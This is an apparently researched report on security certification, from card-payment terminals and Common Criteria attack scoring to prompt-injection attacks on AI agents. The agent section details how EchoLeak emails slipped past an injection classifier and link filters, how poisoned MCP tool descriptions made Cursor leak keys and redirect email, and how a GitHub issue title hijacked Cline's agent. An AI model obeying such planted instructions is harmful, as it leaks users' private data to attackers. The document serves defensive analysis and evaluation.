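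Encrypting the PIN might not have been enough to protect it either. A card begins each transaction by sending the terminal a list of the ways it can check a PIN. On eight of the 15 cards the researchers examined, this list had no digital signature. An attacker who could alter the traffic could remove the encrypted option from the list, and the terminal would then send the PIN unencrypted. A bank that paid for cards that support encryption could therefore still lose that protection if the firm that prepared them did not sign the list.

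An engineer working on one part of the system had little chance of seeing all this. The core EMV specifications ran to 726 pages, with another 2,126 pages on testing and 810 from Visa, and many decisions that affected security appeared only in individual banks' documents, which outsiders could get only in confidence, if at all. An industry insider told Drimer and colleagues that the requirements for the individual parts of a closely related product met or exceeded best practice, but that the designers had no guidance on how their part fitted into the security of the whole system. They suggest that each designer may hope someone else's work will make up for the limitations of their own.

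APACS, the UK banks' trade association, disputed the researchers' assessment of the risk, saying that tampering was harder than they described, that criminals had simpler methods, and that cases in Britain were minimal. The evidence favours the researchers. Murdoch and colleagues report that criminals were carrying out similar attacks on the Ingenico model before the study appeared. A later version of the study, *Failures of Tamper-Proofing in PIN Entry Devices* (Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson, 2009), describes a conviction for £2 million of fraud through tampered terminals. It also describes a large operation that police exposed in October 2008, in which criminals hid mobile-phone modules inside terminals during or soon after manufacture.

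A better terminal might not have solved the problem. Drimer and colleagues describe a thin, flexible circuit that an attacker could slide into the card slot, between the card and the reader, to transmit the data to a nearby receiver. They had not built the circuit, but it would bypass every tamper sensor in the terminal. They doubt that anyone could make a compact, cheap terminal that met the requirements, and they argue that the profile should never have assumed that a terminal could protect this line.

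### Following each asset across every boundary

Drimer and colleagues propose a general test for finding such gaps. The analyst starts with the assets, meaning anything an attacker would want to steal or alter, and follows each one across every boundary between protected areas, such as the one between the card and the terminal. At each boundary, the analyst asks who protects the asset and whether that protection is adequate. To make this possible, the designers of each protected area write down what they assume about attackers outside it, what data cross its boundary, what guarantees those data need, and how the area protects its contents. The researchers want these statements in an architecture document short enough for every designer to read.

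They applied the test to British card payments as the banks had set them up in 2008. The table shows the main crossings.

| Asset | Where it crosses a boundary | What protected it there |
|---|---|---|
| PIN | From the customer to the terminal | Tamper-proofing around the keypad, though an onlooker or a camera could see the PIN |
| PIN | From the terminal to the card | Only the terminal's physical protection of the line, which the taps defeated |
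| Card details | From the card to the terminal | The same physical protection |
| Card details | From the terminal to the bank | Encryption on some terminals, but not on others |
| Price of the purchase | From the terminal to the customer | Nothing except the honesty of whoever controlled the terminal's display |

A customer can be defrauded even if nobody taps the card's communications, because a bank card has no screen to show its owner what transaction it is approving. Drimer and colleagues describe a customer who uses a crooked ticket machine to pay £2 for parking in London. The machine relays the card's data to a bogus card elsewhere, and the customer's statement shows a purchase of $20,000 worth of casino chips in Macao. Encrypting the PIN does not prevent this attack.

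The test also shows what each remedy would achieve. If cards support encrypted PINs and an attacker cannot force the terminal to send them unencrypted, the terminal no longer has to keep the line physically secure to protect the PIN. If banks stop accepting the magnetic strip, or put a different security code on the chip, the terminal no longer has to secure the line to protect the card details either. The analyst must repeat the test for every relevant combination of options banks might choose, since a line that is safe under one may not be safe under another.

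People still have to do a lot of work to decide which threats matter for each asset and whether each safeguard is strong enough. The test cannot settle those questions, but the people who try to break into the system can use it to choose where to look first.

The 4758 stores the key from which the bank calculates PINs. Its casing protects that key from anyone who tries to break into the card, and the Level 4 certificate was good evidence that it would. But the key also leaves the card whenever a user tells the CCA to export it. The exporter key then protects it only as long as no single person knows the exporter key's value. The FIPS evaluators had not examined the software that was supposed to keep any one person from learning that value.

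## How attacks reach AI agents through content and tools

An AI agent takes instructions in the same ordinary language as the web pages and emails it reads, so anyone who can get text in front of the agent can try to give it instructions. The IBM 4758, by contrast, accepted a fixed set of commands, and nobody could issue one by hiding it in the data the card was encrypting.

### Commands and data in one input

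When a user asks an agent to summarise a document, the software around the model joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and the document into a single input. According to *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), current agents generally have to work this way. The model processes the input as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Developers can mark where the document begins and ends, and they can train the model to ignore instructions between the marks. But the marks are also tokens, and how reliably the model ignores those instructions depends on its training, because no other part of the software enforces the boundary.

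Databases had a similar problem, called SQL injection after the language that programs use to query them. Carelessly written websites pasted whatever a visitor typed into a form straight into a database command. A visitor who typed a piece of SQL instead of a name could read or change the whole database. The fix is the parameterised query, in which the program sends a command with gaps and supplies the visitor's text separately, as values for the gaps. The database never interprets those values as part of the command.

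In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C argues that it is very possible prompt injection will never be fully fixed the way parameterised queries fixed SQL injection. Those queries work because a database handles commands and values differently, so engineers can keep them apart, whereas a language model only predicts the next token, whether the earlier tokens were instructions or data. In his example, a recruiter's system asks a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a line in a CV telling the system to approve it. The model may follow that instruction. Filtering out suspicious phrases won't solve this, because people can reword an instruction in endless ways.

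David C prefers to compare a language model to a "confused deputy", a program that someone with few privileges tricks into using its greater privileges on their behalf. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises designers to assume that attackers will sometimes fool the model, and to limit the damage.

This is a judgement about present technology, not a proof, and he accepts that training and marking can make attacks harder. The difference still matters for certification because a laboratory can read a website's code and confirm that visitors' text enters the database only as values, whereas it can only test a model by trying attacks and counting how many work.

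The idea of attacking a model through the content it reads goes back to *Not What You've Signed Up For* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023), which described indirect prompt injection and showed that hidden text on a web page could make a chatbot override its rules. In *Fundamental Risks in the Current Deployment of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), co-author Fritz recalls that the group predicted these weaknesses before companies deployed models in such settings. He attributes the weaknesses to the lack of separation between data and instructions, and says it is still unclear how to separate the two.

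That weakness has hardly changed since 2023, but companies now connect models to mailboxes, internal files and software repositories, and a common standard lets users add tools from strangers. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reports that criminals are developing tools for attacking agents with this method.

### Who can write to an agent

An agent's attack surface includes every source of text or images that can reach the model's input. The table lists the main channels.

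| Channel | Who can write to it | What a misled agent might do |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | Anyone who runs a site or can post a comment on one | Give the user false information, or open an address that carries the user's data to the attacker |
| Email and documents | Anyone who knows the user's address, or who can add files to a store that the agent searches | Look through the user's other messages and files and disclose them |
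| Tool outputs | The tool's operator, and anyone whose text the tool passes on | Reveal details of the user's computer, or call other tools |
| Tool descriptions | Whoever maintains the tool | Misuse that tool or any other that the agent holds |
| Stored memory | Anyone whose text the agent saves for later | Follow the planted instruction in future sessions |
| Images | Anyone who can supply a picture that the agent views | Whatever the same words in a document could cause |
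| Messages from other agents | The other agents' owners, and anyone who has hijacked one of those agents | Carry out a harmful request that seems to come from a partner |

Web pages and email are the most open channels, because the attacker needs no account with the victim's organisation. Documents vary in how easily an attacker can submit them. A job applicant can send a CV to any company that is hiring, but only people with write permission can add files to an internal knowledge base.

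The operator of a reputable tool can also plant instructions in its output. In December 2026 a developer found that ordinary queries through Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool were returning errors that contained instructions for AI agents. *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the instructions told the agent to send back the user's login name, the computer's public internet address, the agent's operating instructions and a list of its tools. Alibaba Cloud described this as a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse and said it would stop returning such prompts. It is not known whether any agent sent the data, and another user could not reproduce the behaviour. The developer had checked that the connection carried a valid digital certificate for Alibaba's domain, which was good evidence of who had sent the response but not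 of whether an agent could safely follow the instructions in it.

An attack saved to an agent's memory can outlast the page or email that carried it. The agent rereads its saved notes in later sessions, when a planted instruction may look like something the user asked it to remember. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, lists memory poisoning as one of four attacks on agents that separate research teams published within about ten days in July 2026.

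Models that accept images can read words in them, so a filter that scans only text will miss an instruction in a screenshot. Messages between agents can also carry attacks, since developers may have set up the receiving agent to act on its partners' requests. Fritz reports that systems in which several agents negotiate were just as vulnerable to adversarial behaviour.

### How permissions turn a reply into an action

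If a chatbot without tools follows a planted instruction, it gives a bad answer, which the user may notice and ignore. An agent's reply can also contain a tool call, a structured request, such as an email's recipient and text, that the surrounding software carries out. That software may check whether the agent is allowed to send email, but this check cannot determine whether the user or a web page prompted the request. David C therefore advises designers to ask what an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools, and to treat the worst answer as the possible impact.

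An AI agent is vulnerable to data theft when it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. Willison (2025), a software developer who follows these attacks closely, calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". An agent that lacks any one of the three cannot leak private data to an outsider by this route. It could still do other harm, since an agent with no way to send data out may be able to delete files.

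Permissions also determine whether a person can stop the attack. In July 2026, Manifold Security described a flaw in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's assistant for the Chrome browser. The assistant ran certain built-in tasks after a click without checking that a person had clicked. Another browser extension could forge the click and make Claude read the user's email, documents and calendar. According to Constantin, Manifold rated the flaw as high severity by default, but critical if the user had turned on "Act without asking", because Claude then read the data silently.

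### EchoLeak: from an email to a possible leak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers an employee's questions by searching the emails, files, internal sites and Teams chats that the employee can see and adding relevant passages to the model's input. Outsiders cannot use an organisation's Copilot, but in January 2025 researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could steal data through it by sending an employee one email. They called the flaw EchoLeak. Ravia (2025) gives the discoverers' account in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*.

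The email first had to get past a classifier, a program Microsoft had trained to recognise prompt injection. The researchers phrased their instructions as if for the human recipient and never mentioned AI or Copilot. The classifier did not flag the email.

Copilot then had to retrieve the email in a search. The researchers did not know exactly how the search worked, but assumed it favoured passages close in meaning to the employee's question. They wrote a long email with sections on subjects staff often ask about, such as onboarding and leave, and repeated the instructions in each one. When an employee asked Copilot about one of these subjects, the planted instructions entered the model's input alongside confidential material.

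The instructions were for the model to pick out the most sensitive information in its input and add it to the end of a web address on the attacker's server. Anyone who opened the address would send that information to the server as part of the request. Copilot was supposed to remove outside links from its answers, but it missed links in a less common format. The employee would still have had to click the link, so the researchers made Copilot present the address as an image, which browsers fetch automatically.

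The one remaining safeguard was a rule on Copilot's web page that let the browser load images only from approved domains, most of them Microsoft's. But one of these domains belonged to Teams and offered a service that fetches content from outside addresses. The browser requested the image from Teams, which forwarded the request, including the confidential information, to the attacker's server. The researchers could also stop Copilot from citing the email as a source, so the employee had little chance of tracing the leak.

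*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) calls the attack "zero-click" because the victim does not have to click on anything. The victim must still use Copilot, and in Aim Security's demonstration the leak followed a question about a subject mentioned in the email (SC Media, *Microsoft 365 Copilot 'zero-click' vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, 2025). The attacker could obtain only what was in the model's input at that moment, but this could include the whole conversation and any documents Copilot had retrieved.

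Aim Security reported the flaw to Microsoft privately. Microsoft finished fixing it on its own servers in May 2025, so customers did not have to install anything, and both companies disclosed it on 11 June. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) records that Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Microsoft said that nobody had exploited the flaw outside the research and, according to Ravia, confirmed that no customers were affected. EchoLeak is therefore evidence of a serious weakness in a widely used product, but not of theft.

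Accounts differ on how new EchoLeak was. Reddy and Gujral write that people had largely considered such attacks theoretical. Willison called it an extended variant of leaks already found in a dozen products. Ravia claims only that earlier attacks needed the user to direct the chatbot to a malicious source, or were tightly limited in what they could leak.

Researchers soon demonstrated a similar leak, ShadowLeak, in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. An attacker's email contained hidden instructions for the agent to find sensitive messages and visit a web address that included their contents. The agent made this request from OpenAI's servers, so a company monitoring its employees' browsers and computers might not have detected the leak. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025, and there was no evidence of a campaign against real users. Microsoft has since disclosed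 and fixed further flaws that exposed information through Copilot, including CVE-2026-42824 and CVE-2026-26129.

### A poisoned tool description

A planted email has no effect until the agent retrieves it, whereas a tool's description can influence the model as soon as the user connects the tool, even if the agent never uses it.

Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking AI systems to outside services. Each service, called an MCP server, defines each tool it offers. The definition can include a name, a description and the required request format, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Flags MCP Tool Descriptions as Hidden AI Agent Attack Path* (2026). The model reads these definitions and decides which tool to call.

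On 1 April 2025, the security company Invariant Labs showed how a tool's maintainer could use the tool's description to steal private files. Its *MCP Security Notification* (2025) describes a tool that appeared only to add two numbers. The tool's description also contained instructions to read private files on the user's computer and include their contents in the request to the tool. When the researchers connected the tool to Cursor, a popular coding agent, Cursor read a configuration file that typically holds passwords for other services and a private key for logging in to other computers, and sent both to the tool's server. Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but the approval window did not show the full request, so the user could not see the stolen key.

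In a second experiment, the researchers connected Cursor to two servers. A trusted server provided a tool for sending email, and a malicious one provided the adding tool, whose description now included false rules for using the email tool. Cursor then sent every email to the attacker's address, even when the user had named a different recipient. The attack worked without the agent having to call the malicious tool. A user checking the conversation would have seen only the trusted email tool in use, with the wrong address easy to miss in the details of the request.

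A certificate for the email tool would not have prevented this, because the email tool worked correctly. The attack relied on the model reading the descriptions of all connected tools together. To evaluate one tool in this setting, a laboratory would need to know which other tools the agent might be connected to.

Invariant Labs sells protection for agents and tested only Cursor, so its experiments show that the attack is possible but not how common it is. In June 2026, Microsoft (2026) provided better evidence that attackers use it, reporting that the technique had appeared that year against a growing range of companies' agents. Microsoft illustrated it with an invented finance team whose agent handles suppliers' invoices. The team's service owner approves an outside tool that checks bank details, without a separate security review of the tool. The tool's developer later changes its description,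 and in The Hacker News's (2026) account, the agent then attaches thirty unpaid invoices to its next request.

### Cline and the issue title

In February 2026 an attacker published an unauthorised version of Cline, an open-source coding agent with millions of installations. The attacker apparently gained access through an AI agent that Cline's maintainers used.

Cline's developers work on GitHub, where anyone with an account can report a problem by opening an "issue". On 21 December 2025 they added an agent, based on Anthropic's Claude, to read and respond to new issues. The software copied each issue's title directly into the model's prompt, and the agent could run commands on the machine where it worked. *Clinejection* (2026), by security researcher Adnan Khan, describes how a title could make the agent install a software package chosen by the attacker. Khan tested this on a copy of the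 project, and the agent installed the package every time.

The agent's GitHub permissions let it read the project's code and write to issues, but not publish anything. But its job shared a store of temporary files with another automated job, which built and published a new test version of Cline every night. An attacker who controlled the agent's job could replace files in the store. The nightly job would then load those files and run the attacker's code, with access to the credentials for publishing Cline. Those credentials also worked for the normal releases that most users installed.

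Khan reported the problem on 1 January 2026 and tried several more times to reach the company. He got no useful response and published his findings on 9 February. Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) says that the company removed the vulnerable jobs within 30 minutes. It also tried to cancel the exposed credentials, but deleted the wrong one for npm, the service from which users download Cline's command-line version. On 17 February someone used the credential that was still active to publish a version that also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent.

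The altered version stayed available for about eight hours. *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports roughly 4,000 downloads. OSV's advisory, *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), rated the severity as low because OpenClaw is a legitimate program and the rest of Cline was unchanged. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*, Cline found no evidence that the incident had exposed users' data. The low rating reflects what the attacker chose to install, but the same access would have allowed them to install something much more harmful.

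The link between the issue title and the stolen credential is a reconstruction. In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, Bargury (2026) used public records to recover a deleted issue from 28 January whose title contained planted instructions. The attacker had probably found Khan's test copy, which was public at the time. Bargury thinks the attacker was a bug hunter demonstrating the flaw. The files the attacker ran are gone, but the recovered issue, the nightly job's failures over the following days and Cline's admission of the vulnerability all fit the reconstruction.

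Khan also pointed out that Cline advertised compliance with SOC 2, a framework for auditing a company's controls, and that one might expect such a company to monitor its security inbox. Cline acknowledged that its response had been unacceptably slow.

### Testing the model and testing the system

A test of the model alone consists of prompts and a way to grade the replies. Such a test could have measured how readily Copilot's model follows instructions in a retrieved email, but it could not have revealed that Copilot's link filter missed one format or that an approved Teams service would pass requests to outsiders. Those weaknesses were in the software around the model, and so were the repairs that Reddy and Gujral describe. The repairs included removing certain links and images from incoming content and adding an option to exclude outside messages from some of Copilot's answers.

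Even a test of the whole product can miss the attack if it covers only the conversation. Bahmad (2026), in *Attack surfaces and the checkpoint flow*, imagines a team that builds a customer-support chatbot with a searchable store of documents. The team attacks the chat box thoroughly and scans the replies for passwords and personal data, and the chatbot passes. After launch, someone with access to the store adds a document containing hidden instructions. When a customer asks an ordinary question, the chatbot retrieves the document and discloses confidential identifiers. Bahmad, who manages penetration tests at the security company NVISO, calls the team's results "green tests on the wrong attack surface". The team's test plan never listed retrieved documents.

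The same model can be nearly harmless in one product and dangerous in another. Suppose that a company uses one model in three places:

- A writing aid reads only what the employee types and has no tools. Outsiders can reach it only by persuading the employee to paste in their text, and the worst result is bad prose or advice.
- A mail assistant reads messages from strangers and can search the employee's files. If it can also send messages or load outside images, it has all three parts of Willison's trifecta.
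- A coding agent reads public bug reports and can run commands. An attacker who misleads it may gain control of a machine and, as at Cline, of whatever else that machine can reach.

The model's score would be the same for all three, since they use the same model. The score is still useful, because a model that resists planted instructions lowers the risk wherever a company uses it. But someone who sees only the score cannot tell who can write to the system or how much damage a successful attack would do.

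CAISI's experiments show that results can vary even within one system. CAISI tested agents running on a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in simulated workplaces, with malicious instructions planted in the material they read. It then made more dangerous actions possible, such as downloading and running an untrusted program from a command line. The attacks succeeded far more often for some malicious tasks than for others, and the tasks differed greatly in how much harm they would do. Averaging over all the tasks concealed the fact that running a malicious program was both likely to succeed and highly damaging.

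A laboratory testing a system therefore needs a list of everything the agent reads and every tool it can use, including each tool's permissions. The model's developer usually cannot supply this, because customers choose the tools. Khan advised Cline to let the agent read files and use only the few GitHub commands it needed, without general access to the command line. The maintainers could have made that change without replacing the model, and the model's benchmark scores would have stayed the same.

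## How much attack effort a certificate represents

An evaluation needs a limit on how hard the attacker will try, as well as a list of threats and a boundary. Common Criteria expresses this limit as attack potential, a points score for the time, skill and resources an attack takes. Laboratories look for attacks up to the level stated in the certificate.

### Scoring an attack

The general method comes from Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022). An evaluator scores each attack on five factors.

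| Factor | Fewest points | Most points |
|---|---|---|
| Time to find the attack and carry it out | A day or less: 0 | More than six months: 19 |
| Expertise | Layman: 0 | Experts in several fields: 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public information: 0 | Secrets that only a few of the developer's staff know: 11 |
| Opportunity | Unlimited access: 0 | At least a month's access, or at least 100 samples: 10 |
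| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Several kinds of bespoke equipment: 9 |

Intermediate scores include 6 points for a single expert and 4 for specialised equipment, such as tools for analysing a chip's power use. The evaluator adds up the points for each attack that works and uses the lowest total to judge which attackers the product resists. Smartcards have a separate scale.

| Attackers the product resists | Lowest total, general method | Lowest total, smartcards |
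|---|---|---|
| None of the rated levels | 0–9 | 0–15 |
| Basic | 10–13 | 16–20 |
| Enhanced-Basic | 14–19 | 21–24 |
| Moderate | 20–24 | 25–30 |
| High | 25 or more | 31 or more |

Suppose an expert with specialised equipment, unlimited access to the product and only public information about it breaks it in a day. The attack scores 10 points under the general method, and the product still counts as resisting "basic" attackers. To count as resisting "high" attackers, the product would have to withstand the same expert for more than four months.

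Common Criteria works through an easier attack, on a log-in that asks for a number of four to six digits. The digits may not repeat or run in sequence. In the worst case users choose only four digits, which leaves 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 − 14 = 5,026 possibilities. The terminal locks for an hour after the sixth wrong guess, but it resets its count after five minutes, so an attacker can make five guesses every five minutes, or 60 an hour, without locking it. Finding the number takes 2,513 guesses on average, or about 42 hours. A layman with ordinary equipment could do this within days. The attack scores 1 point, and a product with this log-in would fail at every level.

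Common Criteria states that its point values are not mathematically proven and may need adjusting for particular technologies. It adds that several weaknesses may be easier to exploit together than their separate scores indicate.

*Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), a draft from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, adapts the method for the EU's certification scheme. This version was not yet binding when published. Evaluators score each attack twice, once for finding and demonstrating it and once for repeating it on another card, and add the two scores. For the second score, evaluators assume that a different attacker has step-by-step instructions from the first. If the first attacker extracts a master key that all the cards share, repeating the attack adds no points, because the instructions would include the key.

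The smartcard method counts how many cards the attacker needs instead of how long the attacker has access to them, and it grades equipment mainly by price. Anything up to €10,000 is standard, and anything over €200,000 is bespoke. It also adds a sixth factor for special samples that the developer lends to the laboratory. These may let the evaluator switch off some protections or choose the secret key, which makes testing much faster. The attack then receives up to 9 extra points, depending on how hard it would be for a real attacker to get such a sample.

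### The search at the lowest level

Common Criteria has five levels of vulnerability analysis. At the first two, the product has to resist only basic attackers.

In a first-level analysis, the evaluator first searches public sources, such as mailing lists and security forums, for weaknesses that might affect the product. The evaluator may drop a weakness if the assumed environment would prevent attackers from exploiting it, for instance because only authorised people can touch the device. For the rest, the evaluator writes tests that another laboratory could repeat, runs them, and follows up any surprising results.

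Evaluators do not have to test attacks that require more than basic attack potential. If they notice a harder attack, they record it as a residual vulnerability, and the product can still pass. From the second level up, evaluators also study the product's specifications and design for unpublished weaknesses.

A search like this can catch a vendor who ships an old component with a well-known vulnerability, but the result goes out of date quickly. The Swedish Certification Body for IT Security's *Scheme Note 22* (2022) tells evaluators to search the public databases again if 30 days or more pass before they finish their final report.

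### Flaws that the highest levels missed

The highest level of analysis involves much more work, but that work is still limited. For a new chip, ENISA expects about three person-months of testing. It says evaluators are unlikely to spend more than three months attacking a product, so they use partial results to estimate how long more time-consuming attacks would take.

Researchers have found serious flaws in chips and cards that had passed demanding evaluations. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023), a study of the public certificate record, is the source for the certificates of the first three products below. The year in a certificate's number gives only a rough idea of how long a flaw went unnoticed, because the faulty code may be older than the certificate.

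| Attack | Flaw | Certified product | Time unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROCA (2017) | Infineon's software generated RSA encryption keys that were practical to crack | Infineon's M7892 security chip, with certificates from 2012 | About five years |
| TPM-Fail (2019) | The time a chip took to sign data revealed information about its secret key | An STMicroelectronics security chip for computers, with a Common Criteria certificate from 2018 and a FIPS 140-2 certificate | About one year |
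| Minerva (2019) | The same kind of timing leak | The Athena IDProtect smartcard, with a Common Criteria certificate from 2012 and a FIPS 140-2 certificate | About seven years |
| EUCLEAK (2024) | One step in Infineon's signing software took a varying amount of time, which an attacker could detect from the chip's electromagnetic emissions | Infineon chips, including the one in the YubiKey 5, a device for logging in to online accounts | 14 years |

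Thomas Roche of the French security company NinjaLab, who discovered EUCLEAK, reported that the flaw went undetected through about 80 evaluations at the highest levels. These were not independent attempts to find it, because a laboratory evaluating a product built on a certified chip normally takes the chip's properties from the earlier certification. ENISA says that evaluators should not use their special samples to repeat the chip's evaluation. This saves much duplicate work, but a flaw that the first laboratory misses can pass into many later products without anyone looking for it again.

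ROCA spread in this way. Janovsky and colleagues linked 16 certificates directly to the vulnerability and found another 119 that referred to those 16. A reference is a reason to check a product, not proof that it was vulnerable. In June 2017 an Austrian organisation warned other EU countries, naming two affected products. Estonia's identity cards used a different certified chip with the same faulty software, and the Estonian government did not realise this from the warning. It learned of the problem only in early September, shortly before elections in which people could use the cards to vote online.

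The Athena card in the Minerva case used a certified set of cryptographic functions from Atmel. The security target for that set, a certification document, described a secure version of some functions with protection against power analysis and a fast version without it. The card's developers probably used the fast version by mistake. Atmel had disclosed the limitation in a 2009 document, but the card was still certified in 2012.

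Certification documents can also help attackers. In 2021 researchers extracted a key from the NXP chip in Google's Titan security key by measuring the chip's electromagnetic emissions. Attacking the chip directly would have been very hard, so they searched public certification reports for smartcards built on similar chips. They practised on one of those cards, which gave them more control. Roche later used the same approach in EUCLEAK, with a programmable card whose chip was similar to the YubiKey's.

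ENISA calls such a card a "sibling product". If anyone can buy one, but few people know that it can replace the developer's special sample, using it adds 2 points to the attack's score. Using a sample that never leaves the developer's organisation would add 9. If the laboratory doesn't know about a sibling product, the score could therefore be 7 points higher, enough to move a chip from "enhanced-basic" to "high".

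These cases show that a "high" rating cannot rule out a practical attack. They are weak evidence of how often the ratings are wrong, because researchers had good reason to study chips that so many products depended on, and they rarely publish failed attacks. Evaluators can also misjudge effort in simpler devices, such as the card terminals that the Cambridge researchers tapped with a paperclip.

### What the certificate record shows

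The best evidence that certification does some good comes from Janovsky and colleagues' full study. They collected the public records of 1,631 active and 3,725 archived Common Criteria certificates. Their program converted the security targets, certification reports and updates to text, then used 472 patterns to search them for details such as assurance levels.

The program then looked for each product in the National Vulnerability Database, the US government's public list of known vulnerabilities. A match required the same manufacturer, a compatible version number and a similar product name. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 100 matched certificates by hand and judged 89% of the matches correct. The program found 3,114 vulnerabilities affecting 362 certified products. About 59% of them became public only after certification.

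The researchers tested whether products that had met stricter assurance requirements had fewer or milder vulnerabilities while their certificates were valid. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. A negative value means that stricter requirements tend to go with fewer or milder vulnerabilities, and a value near zero means that there is little tendency either way.

| Requirement | Correlation with number of vulnerabilities | Correlation with average severity |
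|---|---|---|
| Tracking of product versions and changes | −0.08 | −0.35 |
| Range of items under that tracking | −0.07 | −0.35 |
| Vulnerability analysis | −0.08 | −0.34 |
| Test coverage | −0.03 (not significant) | −0.33 |
| Independent testing | −0.05 | −0.29 |
| Description of the product's security interfaces | −0.06 | −0.24 |
| Overall evaluation assurance level | −0.02 (not significant) | −0.28 |

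Stricter requirements went with slightly fewer vulnerabilities, but the relationship was too weak to be of much practical use. The link with severity was clearer. Janovsky and colleagues call it strong, although a correlation of −0.35 leaves most of the variation unexplained. Requirements for how vendors repair flaws were not associated with fewer or less severe vulnerabilities.

Certification may have caused some of this improvement, since a laboratory that tests more thoroughly should find more of the dangerous bugs. But the two strongest correlations were for tracking versions and changes, which a well-organised company may do anyway, and such a company might write safer software even without a certificate. Companies also tend to seek different certification levels for different kinds of product, which alone could produce a correlation.

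The data also have gaps. The program found a database entry for only 13% of certificates, so a product may show no vulnerabilities only because the program found no entry for it. The researchers had to leave smartcards out of the correlations because that industry rarely reports flaws to the database. They found only two distinct vulnerabilities for the whole category, ROCA and the one in the Titan key. The correlations therefore don't cover the products for which the "high" rating matters most.

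The study also counted vulnerabilities throughout each product, including parts outside the target of evaluation. This count is useful to buyers, who use the whole product, but it may be an unfair measure of a laboratory's work because it includes flaws in parts the laboratory never examined. Janovsky and colleagues give the example of a certified network camera whose evaluation assumed that no attacker could connect a malicious device to its local network. The laboratory probably never tested the camera's network connection, so a flaw there would not show how well it had tested the rest.

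### Why a defender can find 10,000 bugs and miss the one that matters

Even a very large testing effort may not protect a complex product. In *System Evaluation and Assurance*, Anderson shows why with a simplified calculation. He supposes that an operating system has a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours of testing to find on average. An attacker who can do 1,000 hours of testing a year will find about one:

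1,000,000 × 1,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000 = 1

The defender has the source code, dozens of specialists and control of the evaluation laboratories, and does 10 million hours of testing a year. This testing finds about 10,000 bugs, which is 1% of the total, so the chance that the defender has found the attacker's bug is also 1%.

Even if the defender hires 50,000 graduates and does 100 million hours of testing a year, it will take about ten years to find the bug the attacker found. By then the attacker will have found nine more, and the vendor may have stopped fixing the bugs the defender finds because there are too many of them.

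Anderson points out that real bugs are not independent. If most are of one type, a single improvement to programming tools may remove that whole group, although the industry took many years to deal even partly with one common type. His main advice is to put the essential protection in something simple enough to verify. Simplicity is also the best argument for evaluating smartcards. They are far smaller than operating systems, so three months of expert testing can cover much more of the product, though EUCLEAK shows that the testing may still miss something.

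### How AI attackers date the ratings

An effort rating can become too high even if the product never changes. Anderson describes insurance laboratories that require a lock to resist picking for ten minutes. Ten years later, better picks may open the same lock in two or three minutes. Tools for bumping, another way of opening locks that the test didn't cover, may also have improved. Laboratories in some countries, such as Germany, have been willing to withdraw old certificates, while American ones have been reluctant, perhaps for fear of lawsuits.

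ENISA expects its smartcard tables to need revision as computers become more powerful and tools become cheaper. AI models can also reduce the time and expertise an attack needs, and they have improved quickly. In an April 2026 report, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) described how OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved a reverse-engineering task, which involves working out how a program operates without its source code. According to Digital Today, the model took 10 minutes and 22 seconds, and AISI estimated that a human expert might need about 12 hours.

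AISI also tests whether models can attack a whole simulated company network. It reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete its earlier 32-step exercise, succeeding in three of ten attempts. On 1 December 2026, AISI published results for a harder network called Zero Energy. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes it as a company network whose designers worked from a threat model, put the design through a security review, and did not deliberately leave a way in.

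OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy in all 12 of its attempts without human help. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used an estimated $50 of computing. The conditions favoured the model:

- AISI had switched off its safeguards against helping with cyberattacks, which are on in the public version;
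- no security team was watching the network or responding to the attack;
- a mistake in the setup gave the model more access at the start than AISI had intended.

A real attacker might have to get past the safeguards, and a company's security team might notice the intrusion. The result still shows that a model can find and carry out a long attack on a well-designed network for very little money. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience now.

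Models still fail at some harder tasks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests in which models looked for unknown vulnerabilities in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges, and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved 17%. Neither solved any in the top category, "elite".

An invented example shows how help from AI could change a rating. Suppose a laboratory evaluates a firewall and finds one attack that works. The attack would take an expert two months, using specialised equipment, public information and a copy of the firewall bought to practise on. Then suppose an AI model lets a less skilled person do the same work in a week. The points used to rate the attack come from Common Criteria's general method.

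| Factor | Expert without AI | Less skilled attacker, freely available AI | Less skilled attacker, restricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Expertise | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Opportunity | 0 | 0 | 0 |
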